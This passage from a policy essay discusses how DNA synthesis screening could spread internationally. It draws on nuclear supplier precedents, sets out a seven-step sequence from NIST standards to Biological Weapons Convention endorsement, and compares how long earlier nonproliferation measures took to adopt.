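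Rival powers have a mixed record of cooperating on nuclear supply rules. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote common rules during the Cold War because both feared the spread of nuclear weapons. But China later kept selling reactors to Pakistan, a friendly state. Screening is mainly meant to stop terrorists and other individuals, whom neither the United States nor China wants to arm, so agreement should be easier. Agreement on AI models will be harder because the two governments are competing to build them.

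### Checking without an IAEA

Pathogens are much harder to account for than uranium, but outsiders can check how well a supplier screens orders. NTI reports that NIST will test both screeners and suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them. An international body could place disguised test orders in any country that allowed it, much as *Global Shell Games* tested company-formation firms. Experts can also test an AI model without the developer's permission if its weights are published.

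These methods could show whether companies follow a screening rule, which is more than the supplier clubs know about most countries that copied their lists. They would not find a government's secret weapons programme, because the programme could make its own DNA.

### A plausible path for synthesis screening

Screening would probably have to pass through several governments before a universal body endorsed it:

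1. NIST writes the American standards and tests the screening software before the policy takes full effect in October 2027. It needs money from Congress to do this.
2. Congress extends the duty to all suppliers. Even if a merged bill passes early in 2027, the year that NTI would give the Commerce Department to write binding rules points to 2028 at best.
3. The European Parliament and EU governments finish the Biotech Act. Other parliaments also have to act. New Zealand has a bill that would make screening mandatory, and a 2025 report recommended a system for South Korea.
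4. The Commerce Department and the European Commission accept each other's tests, perhaps by relying on a common ISO standard. A supplier in Seoul could then qualify for both markets at once.
5. China's government requires its own suppliers to screen. It could do so under its Biosecurity Law without joining any club.
6. The Australia Group's members agree to consider, before they license the export of a DNA synthesiser, whether it blocks unauthorised jobs. Their next plenary is in mid-2027.
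7. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention endorse screening, the 1540 Committee records it in its matrices, and donors help states that lack expertise.

Endorsement would be easier near the end of this sequence. In 1995 most parties to the nuclear treaty endorsed a supply condition that they already met. Most countries probably have few or no DNA suppliers, so accepting a screening duty would place little burden on them. But they would need to be confident that their scientists could still buy DNA cheaply. If suppliers began refusing ordinary orders from Nairobi because checking the customer was too much trouble, the old complaint about a cartel would return.

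The sequence could easily stall in Congress, which has not yet passed either bill, or in Beijing. Without a Chinese rule, American and European demands would still reach Chinese companies that want to sell abroad, but not those that sell only at home.

### How long earlier steps took

| Step | Period | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Bush's proposal to Resolution 1540 | 2003–04 | 7 months |
| Australia Group decision on marine toxins to Singapore's law | 2022–24 | 27 months |
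| Full-scope safeguards rule to endorsement by the nuclear treaty's parties | 1992–95 | 3 years |
| Australia Group's adherence procedure to its third adherent | 2014–25 | 11 years |
| First industry screening protocols to the American policy with verified screening | 2009–26 | 17 years |
| Model Additional Protocol to 143 protocols in force | 1997–2024 | 27 years |

The Security Council acted fastest, but some states still had no export control law 22 years later. The 1995 endorsement of full-scope safeguards came three years after the club agreed to them, but the club had taken fourteen years to agree after some suppliers asked for them in 1978. Synthesis screening has already been through a similar period, since two industry groups published protocols in 2009 and the US government issued its first guidance in 2010.

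If Congress and the EU act soon, binding rules could cover many suppliers outside China by about 2030. If laws spread at the pace of the Additional Protocol, most countries might not have them until the 2040s, but the few countries with large DNA industries matter far more than the total number of countries with laws.

Biological AI models change too quickly for this timetable. A developer could train and publish several new models in the 27 months it took to add a few toxins to Singapore's law.
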